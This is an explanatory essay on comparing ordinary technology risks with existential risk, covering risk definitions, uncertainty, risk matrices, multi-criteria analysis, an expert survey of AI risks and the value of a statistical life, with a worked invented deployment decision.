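# Weighing ordinary risks against existential risk in decisions about new technologies

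## What kinds of risk does a technology transition carry?

A technology transition is the period in which a society adopts a technology that changes how much of it works. Electrification and the spread of the motor car were past transitions, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the main present case. Company managers or government officials usually decide whether and when to introduce such a technology, and they have to decide before they know how it will turn out. The product may fail, customers may not want it, or courts may make the company pay for the harm it does. A few technologies also carry some chance of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

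Companies and governments have long experience with failed products and lawsuits. Engineers test for faults, insurers charge a premium to cover them, and courts decide who pays for the damage. These methods work poorly for extinction, because no courts or insurers would be left afterwards. A single choice, such as a launch date, can change both the chance of a lawsuit and the chance of extinction, so whoever makes it is trading one risk against the other, even if they never calculate the trade-off.

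### Ordinary risks

In everyday speech, a risk is a chance of loss. It combines how likely the loss is with how bad it would be. The ordinary risks of a decision about a technology are its technical, commercial, economic, legal and political risks. These five broad categories are enough to show who gets hurt and how, though other lists are more detailed. For the move from fossil fuels to renewable energy, Cambridge Judge Business School's *How firms can prioritise risks in the low-carbon transition* (2025) groups 141 risks into six classes (financial, geopolitical, technology, environmental, social and governance).

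Technical risk is the chance that the technology does not do what its makers intended. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, went into service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing everyone on board, and investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin.

Commercial risk is the risk that a technology works but the company loses money on it. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite phone network and began service in November 1998. The phones worked as promised, but they were bulky and expensive, and ordinary mobile networks had spread in the meantime. The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

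Economic risk falls on people outside the company, such as workers whose skills lose their market value, residents of regions that depended on the old industry, and owners of equipment that nobody needs any more. Power looms caused the earnings of Britain's hand-loom weavers to collapse in the first half of the nineteenth century. Coal plant owners now worry about "stranded assets", which Cambridge Judge Business School describes as resources that lose their value because of unexpected changes in technology or regulation.

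Legal risk is the chance that courts or regulators make somebody pay, possibly decades after the sale. Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still solvent, because of the injury claims it expected. Political risk comes from governments and voters. Within days of the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, although nothing had changed in the German reactors themselves, and parliament voted that summer to close all the others by 2022.

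These categories overlap. The Comet's failure was technical, but it also gave American manufacturers time to take the market. Daniel Ralph, academic director of the centre that drew up the Cambridge list, sees the same overlap in climate risk, where physical damage could both speed up the move away from fossil fuels and weaken trust between populations and their governments.

Over the long run, societies have gained much more than they have lost from taking ordinary risks. Beckstead and Ord (2014) note in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* that average incomes in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in 150 years, while life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80 years. Technology was not responsible for all of this, but the figures already reflect the harm from its accidents and side effects. They are strong evidence of an overall gain, even though some people,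 such as hand-loom weavers, lost out. But they tell us little about the risk of a catastrophe that would leave no one to keep records, because people can compile such figures only if that catastrophe hasn't happened.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail" what it might become. Bostrom distinguished these risks from endurable global disasters, which humanity could recover from even if very many people died. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable.

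Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses much the same idea in *The Precipice*. The review *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* reports his definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described two ways of losing that potential without extinction. A catastrophe might damage the environment so badly that the survivors could never rebuild and would remain foragers. Or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world, an outcome Ord calls "a world in chains".

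Extinction alone is a poor definition for other reasons too. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably die out because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction. It would also not be a disaster if humanity's descendants slowly evolved into a different species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. Greaves also adds a case to Ord's: a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

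Economists tend to simplify the definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) count a catastrophe as existential if it kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. This definition is convenient in a model, but it leaves out intermediate cases, such as a world that stays poor forever but still has some value.

Ordinary and existential risks also increase each other. Ord told Fitch that mass unemployment caused by AI might strain governments enough to make other dangers worse. He guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. A decision-maker who counts unemployment only as an economic risk may therefore underestimate it.

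### Why the two are hard to compare

Ordinary risks are hard to weigh against existential risk because the two differ in how the loss is measured, who bears it, whether anyone can undo it, and what evidence there is about it.

The cost of a recall can be measured in dollars. Deaths are harder to price, but economists do it with the value of a statistical life (what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided). Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent later generations from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether the second effect is a loss. The view Greaves calls totalist measures the goodness of a state of affairs by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, which makes premature extinction enormously bad. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses, so it is much less clear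 how bad extinction would be beyond the deaths themselves. Views that put far more weight on preventing suffering than on adding happiness may not class early extinction as bad at all. Two people who agree on every fact about a technology can therefore differ by orders of magnitude on how bad its worst outcome would be.

Ordinary and existential losses also fall on different people. Shareholders pay for a recall, with some help from insurers, and they stood to gain from the launch. Everyone bears an existential risk, including people who will never own the shares or use the product. Beckstead and Ord call reducing existential risk a global public good, which markets undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Even a large country that looks after its own citizens has reason to spend too little, because much of the benefit goes to foreigners. The costs of regulation, by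 contrast, fall on a few regulators and industries that notice them at once. As Ord remarked to Fitch, many of the people with the most to lose have no vote because they haven't been born yet.

Risks also differ in whether people can recover from them. De Havilland redesigned the Comet, and a new version began flying across the Atlantic in 1958. The loss was irreversible for the passengers who died, as ordinary losses can be, but the industry learned from the wreckage and later aircraft were safer. An existential catastrophe rules out such learning because nobody gets another attempt. Some technologies fall between the two. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss proposals to cool the planet by pumping sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. If the world came to rely on the particles and then stopped adding them, temperatures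 might rise sharply, so abandoning the technology could itself cause the catastrophe.

The last difference between ordinary and existential risks is the evidence available for estimating them. Ord told Fitch that a researcher might need a thousand trials, with about ten occurrences, to establish a one per cent chance by experiment. Airlines and insurers have that much data on many ordinary risks. There are no past cases of existential catastrophe, so Ord thinks people have to rely on evidential probabilities, meaning the degrees of confidence that the best available evidence supports. John F. Kennedy made this sort of judgement about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when he later put the chance of nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy knew more about the crisis than almost anyone, but he had no series of earlier missile crises from which to calculate the odds.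 Ord concedes that this kind of reasoning risks overreaction, because institutions determined never to fail even once may hold humanity back in other ways.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists give "risk" a narrower meaning than the everyday one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses "risk" for situations where people can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each, and "Knightian uncertainty" for those where they can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who complained in 1921 that people used "risk" both for "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and for something quite different. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and considered the weather only moderately so, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about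 the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years.

Experts can always give a probability if pressed, but people may not be willing to act on it. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could no doubt produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on it. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases between having a firm probability and having none, where people know only that the probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. A range of 1.99% to 2% is close to risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

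Under ignorance, people cannot even name the harm. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, no one had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. After chemists proposed the mechanism in 1974, the problem became one of uncertainty and later of measurable risk. Sunstein notes that many problems move in this direction as knowledge grows, which may be a reason to delay a decision, though delay also has drawbacks.

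New technologies tend to involve Knightian uncertainty because they are new, their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and too many factors affect the result. Keynes thought that people facing such uncertainty fall back on conventions, such as treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants. Sunstein gives the example of someone who reasons that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier innovations did none. The British record of rising incomes and longer lives could easily mislead someone in this way. Decision theorists have also proposed formal rules for choosing without probabilities, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

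### State risk and step risk

Existential risks differ in how they depend on time. State risk is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Step risk is danger incurred once, by moving to a new level of technology. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone learns to deflect asteroids. Its clearest example of a step risk is the arrival of advanced AI, where the danger need not grow with the length of the transition. Some authors call step risk "transition risk", which is easy to misread because the Cambridge work on climate uses "transition risks" to mean the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy.

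The usual measure of state risk is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, the hazard rates over all future years add up to a cumulative risk X, and the probability of surviving them is e^(−X). At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If the rate never falls, X grows without limit and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Stagnation is therefore not perfectly safe once any risky technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point in the December 2025 version of their paper, criticizing earlier models in which stagnation carried no danger.

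In their model, the hazard rate from step risk depends on how fast technology is advancing and drops to zero if development stops. Their examples include a virology laboratory working at the frontier of its field and the building of an AI whose effects would be immediate but unknown.

The EA Forum entry then argues that most existential risk comes from steps, since human-made dangers are far larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. This inference is rather loose, because nuclear arsenals are human-made but remain dangerous for as long as they exist.

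### Expected value

Expected value is the most common way to combine the likelihood and size of outcomes in a single number. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a product launch has a 90% chance of earning $200 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million, its expected value is (0.9 × $200 million) − (0.1 × $500 million) = $130 million. No single launch will earn exactly that, but a company with hundreds of similar, unrelated launches could expect to average about $130 million per launch, provided the losses didn't bankrupt it along the way.

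Expected value also helps with a problem in defining existential catastrophe as a permanent loss. People living under a new world dictatorship could not know whether it would last for ever, so they could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened. Greaves suggests judging an event by how much it lowers the expected value of humanity's future. The event counts as an existential catastrophe if the reduction is more than some large fraction of the loss from immediate and painless extinction. Greaves would accept either 90% or 50% as the fraction.

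Greaves also prefers to refine the definition so that it counts only what an event causes, not what it reveals. For example, if AI had made a dictatorship permanent and only its inner circle knew, everyone else would expect a much worse future once they found out, but the discovery itself would do no further damage. For regulators and companies, this means that bad news about a technology does not add to its existential risk, and suppressing the news does not reduce it.

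### An invented decision

Suppose a firm has developed a powerful new technology and can deploy it now, delay it for two years, or abandon it. The following sections all use this case, with the same numbers.

| Option | Existential risk | Chance of a $50 billion recall | Other consequences for the firm | Net loss to society, apart from existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 1% | 20% | None | None (the baseline) |
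| Delay two years | 0.5% | 10% | $40 billion in lost sales and $5 billion in contract penalties; a rival may deploy first | $800 billion |
| Abandon | None from this technology | None | No figure set | $100 trillion of benefits forgone |

The example assumes a world of 8 billion people and values each life at $1 million on average, so extinction counts as a loss of $8,000 trillion. This figure includes only people now alive, not later generations. For simplicity, all the existential risk is extinction risk, and it is a step risk that comes with deployment. The firm is worth $500 billion, so its shareholders cannot lose more than that, however large the damage to everyone else.

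All of these figures are illustrative rather than estimates for a real technology, and $1 million a life is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. Stating the existential risk as exactly 1% or 0.5% also treats the case as risk in the narrow sense, where the probabilities are known. A real firm would probably have a range at best.

Adding the firm's losses from delay to society's $800 billion would count some losses twice and treat transfers as losses. A contract penalty moves money from the firm to its customers, and lost sales either go to someone else or reflect benefits that the $800 billion already covers. The calculation excludes the rival until the section on rivalry.

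The expected cost of a recall is $10 billion if the firm deploys now (a 20% chance of losing $50 billion) and $5 billion if it waits. Waiting therefore saves the firm an expected $5 billion on recalls but costs it $45 billion in sales and penalties, which leaves it $40 billion worse off on its ordinary risks.

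## Can unlike risks be ranked on one scale?

A manager at the hypothetical firm would probably begin with a risk register, a table that lists each risk with a short description, a score, the person responsible and the steps to reduce it. The recall and the contract penalties would each get a row, as would extinction if the firm took it seriously. The board would then compare extinction's score with the others when deciding which risks to focus on.

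### Registers and matrices

Many risk registers follow ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2018 edition sets out a common approach to any type of risk in any industry, and a revision went to ballot in January 2026 (ISO, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the process into five stages. An organisation first sets the scope and decides how much risk it will accept. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each event would be, compares the results with its limits, and works to reduce any risk that exceeds them.

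ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Under this definition, extinction is one of many events that could keep a company from meeting its objectives. For frontier AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

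Many organisations score risks on a matrix with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a number or a traffic-light colour. In Northern Ireland's health service, the HSC Business Services Organisation (2026) rates both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does an almost certain event with negligible consequences. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army example that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6. In that example, a catastrophe that "almost never" happens scores 2.8, the same as a highly likely event with marginal consequences. Wall could find no reason for the choice of numbers.

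Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that the ratings in risk matrices are ordinal, meaning that they only show order, like places in a race. Places don't show how far apart the runners finished, so multiplying such numbers has no clear meaning. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, partly avoids this problem by adding ratings that are roughly logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so the sum approximates a meaningful calculation.

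### How a smaller risk can rank higher

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but an ounce of fuel counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much as the second.

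Better category boundaries would not fix this. Suppose that risk equals frequency times severity, each measured from 0 to 1. On a graph of the two, points with the same risk form a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe event must be less frequent to carry the same risk. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the cells' horizontal and vertical edges can't follow these curves, so some points on the lower-rated side of an edge carry more risk than some points on the higher-rated side.

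A matrix with four cells can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, when risk is measured as frequency times severity. Suppose the matrix splits each axis at 0.5 and calls a risk low if both ratings are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. An event with a frequency and severity of 0.49 is a low risk, although the product is 0.24. An event with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.9 is a medium risk, although the product is only 0.09. Extra rows and columns make the errors smaller but add new boundaries where the same problem occurs.

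The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. That is the usual pattern, partly because people work hardest to prevent severe events. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, the low cell of the four-cell matrix contains risks between 0.125 and 0.141, while every medium risk is below 0.125. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because someone who used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low risk was larger would be wrong every time, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

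Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the idea on real data for twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, the matrix never put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one, although risks in its "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. This is fair for transfusion infections, but the researchers had frequency estimates for every infection, and the worst outcomes were deaths of patients. The result is therefore weak evidence about a matrix that also has to include extinction.

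Cox also worked out which colour schemes are logically consistent. In Eight to Late's account, a consistent matrix must meet three conditions. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase in risk must not change the colour straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should share a colour, at least at the extremes. In any matrix that meets these conditions, the whole bottom row, which holds the least likely events, must be green. The probabilities in that row run down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some tiny risks. If the row holds everything with a chance below 0.2%, a 0.1% chance of extinction is green. An organisation can colour that cell red to draw attention to it, but its colours will then no longer track the size of the risks. A review in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, found inconsistent colouring in most of the oil-industry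 papers examined.

### Where the severity scale stops

The top category on a severity scale usually has a lower limit but no upper limit. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic, a national power cut and a failure of the water supply all count as catastrophic, the highest of five levels. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* associates that level, in an earlier edition, with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. An event that barely passed those thresholds would get the same rating as human extinction, which would kill about eight million times as many people.

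The invented decision shows how much this matters. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* lists five likelihood levels for the national register: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The table below combines these levels with the health service's method of multiplying the two ratings.

| Risk | Chance | Likelihood level | Severity level | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
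| Recall if the firm deploys now | 20% | 4 | 5 | 20 | $10 billion |
| Recall if it delays | 10% | 4 | 5 | 20 | $5 billion |
| Extinction if it deploys now | 1% | 2 or 3 | 5 | 10 or 15 | $80 trillion |
| Extinction if it delays | 0.5% | 2 | 5 | 10 | $40 trillion |

The recall ranks above extinction, even though its expected loss is 8,000 times smaller. Waiting halves the chance of a recall without changing its score. Whether waiting changes the score for extinction depends on whether the firm puts a chance of exactly 1% in the higher or lower category.

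Very unlikely risks may be left off a matrix. According to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), British officials may leave a scenario out of the national assessment, and mark it for later review, if its chance of occurring in the next one to two years is below 1 in 100,000. This is sensible for most emergencies, but a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

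To extend a matrix from 1,000 deaths to extinction, an organisation could add about seven severity levels, each ten times worse than the last. It would also need to place financial losses, deaths and political damage on the same levels. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* accepts a single matrix for different kinds of loss only if the losses can be put in common terms, such as money. The international standard on assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists the difficulty of comparing levels of risk across different kinds of consequence as a weakness of matrices. Users also cannot add risks together, because no number of low risks makes a medium one.

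### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Wall's main objection to risk matrices is that likelihood and outcome are not enough to rank risks. A ranking also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, and a matrix's colours include that preference without stating it. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) makes the preference explicit by having people score the options separately on each thing they care about, then say how much of one they would give up for another.

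The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) describes a simple version. Officials and experts agree on a set of criteria that do not overlap. On each criterion the best option scores 100, the worst scores 0 and the others fall in between. The group gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An option's overall value is then

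V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where each v is the option's score on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion. Finally, the group changes the weights and scores to see whether the ranking holds. In the government's own example, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and trimming two others to make room, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. Robust decision making, which a later section describes, extends this kind of check to a very large number of possible futures.

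Choosing the weights is the hardest part. People naturally give the most weight to whatever sounds most important, but the guidance warns against this. In its example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should hardly affect the choice. A criterion's weight should reflect its "swing", which is the difference between the best and worst options on the list by that criterion and how much that difference matters.

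Two criteria are enough for the invented decision: existential risk and benefits to society. On existential risk, deploying now scores 0, delaying scores 50 and abandoning the technology scores 100. On benefits, deploying now scores 100, and abandoning the technology scores 0. Delaying scores 99.2 because it loses $0.8 trillion of the $100 trillion at stake. The firm's recall costs are too small to affect the result.

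| Weight on existential risk | Deploy now | Delay two years | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **99.0** | 98.7 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 60.0 | **79.5** | 40.0 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 59.8 | **80.0** |

Deploying now ranks first if existential risk has a weight below about 1.6%, delay ranks first from there up to about 66%, and abandonment ranks first above that. The wide middle range strengthens the case for delay, since people with quite different values could agree on it. The range is wide because waiting removes half the danger but gives up less than 1% of what abandonment would.

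The weight given to existential risk depends on which options are being compared. At the example's $1 million a life, cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to zero is worth $80 trillion, and the difference in benefits between the best and worst options is worth $100 trillion. Existential risk therefore gets a weight of about 44%, and delay scores highest. Without abandonment as an option, the differences would shrink to $40 trillion for existential risk and $0.8 trillion for benefits, and the same people with the same values should give existential risk a weight of 98%. The weight therefore doesn't measure how much anyone cares about human survival in general.

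This is easy to get wrong because the scores don't show the size of the risk. Suppose deploying now carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and waiting halved it. The scores would still be 0, 50 and 100, but the swing would be worth only $8 billion. The weight on survival should then fall to about 0.008%, and deploying now would rank first. A group that asked only how important survival is might keep the weight at 80% and give up $100 trillion of benefits.

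Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one criterion does not depend on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) tells analysts to watch for people who answer "it depends" when they compare two criteria. That answer is reasonable when one criterion is extinction risk, since nobody can enjoy a technology's benefits after extinction. A 1% risk lowers the expected benefits by only about 1%, so the simple sum is a reasonable approximation, but it would not be with a 50% risk.

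### Vetoes

In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Some people think nothing should make up for a serious chance of extinction. The Government Analysis Function suggests dealing with such objections by setting an absolute limit on a criterion and removing any option that fails it before scoring.

If the firm refused any existential risk above 0.1%, it would rule out both deployment options, leaving only abandonment, regardless of the $100 trillion of benefits. A 0.5% limit would rule out only immediate deployment, and the firm would then choose between delay and abandonment on their weighted scores. A veto therefore moves the argument from the weight to the limit, which people still have to justify. Later sections discuss risk thresholds, which are limits of this kind. A veto also treats nearly equal risks differently. With a 0.5% limit, benefits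 could outweigh a risk of 0.49% but never one of 0.51%.

Lexicographic methods go further by ranking options on the most important criterion and using the next one only to break ties. If existential risk came first, abandonment would always rank highest in the invented decision, even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

A committee set up by the UK government in 2003 used MCDA to compare ways of managing radioactive waste, a long-lasting hazard. *Nuclear risk management on stage*, written by analysts who took part, calls the committee's recommendations remarkably well received. That is some evidence that the process can win public confidence, though people can welcome a ranking that is wrong. Under the government's 2024 guidance on public spending, officials may use MCDA to narrow down a long list of options, but they must compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness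 analysis.

Making the weights visible still helps when people disagree about values. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that scores AI policies on how much they emphasise five aims, including safety and national security. They argue that every such framework contains value judgements, so its makers should let users see and dispute them. Users decide whether a policy's mix of aims matches their priorities, and the tool does not estimate whether the policy would work.

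### Ranking 24 risks from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in an attempt to put ordinary and catastrophic AI risks on one scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

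The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

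Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, while inequality and unemployment, rated as one risk, and the centralisation of power were at 11% each. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Competition between developers or countries dropped the most places in the ranking, as its estimate fell from 16.6% to 7%.

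How alarming these numbers are depends largely on what "catastrophic" means. The survey gave experts a guide covering ten kinds of harm. For physical harm, the top level was more than "1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". For financial loss, it started at $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

At $10 million a life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion financial threshold. Even at the $1 million a life used in the invented decision, it is ten times the threshold. Valued the same way, extinction would be 8,000 times worse than a million deaths, so at $10 million a life a single category stretches from $100 billion to $80,000 trillion, a factor of 800,000. Environmental harm and dangerous capabilities both scored 12% with mitigation, but the experts may have had a very expensive disaster in mind for one and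 mass death for the other. Their answers therefore don't show how likely they thought extinction was.

The average severity scores have the same problem as the numbers in a matrix. Averaging the levels treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor. Dangerous capabilities averaged 3.49 out of 5 and false information 3.44, even though the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

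Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some AI risks already do that much damage each year. The level below still stops at $10 billion, so the invented firm's $50 billion recall would fall in the gap between the two levels.

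The percentages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not measured frequencies. The experts specialise in AI risk rather than forecasting, some of them volunteered, and they rated only risks in their own fields, all of which may have pushed the estimates up. Some risks had few raters, with only 34 experts claiming expertise in environmental harm. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, instead of one million, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each do not make a catastrophe almost certain, because one event could cause several of these harms together.

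The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it also depends on the question. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first and the centralisation of power second, which fits the severity ratings fairly well. But overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well measures against these risks would work or what they would cost. A government could use the survey to decide which dangers to investigate, but would need that information to decide where to spend money.

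### Untested tools

There is little direct evidence that any of these tools improves decisions about frontier AI. Cox noted in 2008 that hardly anyone had rigorously tested whether matrices improved risk management, even in ordinary industries. Ziosi and colleagues find that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that established methods have been used comparatively little on frontier AI. Some researchers have begun to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. But the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, and some of AI developers' safety practices may conflict with or even undermine the established standards.

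Risks can be missed before scoring begins. A frontier AI system's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so its developer cannot easily foresee every misuse. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A risk that nobody lists never enters the risk register, and a better matrix or more careful weights would not add it.

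## What is avoiding extinction worth in money?

The $1 million per life in the invented decision is a crude version of the value of a statistical life (VSL), which officials routinely use to decide whether a crash barrier or an air pollution limit is worth its cost.

### How governments price a small risk

Economists calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from what people pay to be slightly safer. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Economists call the life statistical because the figure is not the price of any particular person's life.

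In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to find out what people would pay for safety. Economists can ask people directly, or they can look at what people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys.

The US Department of Transportation now uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. A road scheme that is expected to save three lives is therefore worth up to $42.6 million for its safety alone. The VSL rises with prices and incomes. Under the department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, a 1% rise in real income raises it by 1%.

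Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary a good deal. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites $9–11 million from the prices of used cars with and without airbags, but only $3–4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist. Economists also disagree about whether the VSL should be the same for everyone. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US product-safety commission proposed doubling the figure for children, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

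### From small risks to everyone's death

The VSL is a rate of exchange for small changes in risk. Martin and Pindyck write it as

VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) / ((1 − p)u′(w) + p·v′(w))

where w is a person's wealth, p is the chance of death, u is the person's utility if alive and v is utility if dead (which can depend on wealth, because people care about their heirs). The top line is what death costs in utility. The bottom line is the expected utility of one more dollar, so dividing by it turns the cost into dollars.

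Multiplying the VSL by the size of a risk tends to overstate what people would pay to remove large risks. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth $1,000 to each person. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person. Few people could easily pay that much, and each dollar they gave up would hurt more than the one before.

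The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on small risks, so it doesn't show what people would pay to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck warn that people might pay much more than the VSL, but they also cite an estimate in which the VSL is $8.4 million and the price people would pay "at gunpoint" is $447,000. People can't pay more than everything they own, even though they may value their lives more than that.

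At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans total about $4,800 trillion, more than 150 years of American output. No government could pay that much, but none has to, because calculations use the total only after multiplying it by a small probability. Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL for pandemics because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same defence roughly covers a 1% chance of extinction, although that is 100 times the risk VSL studies often consider.

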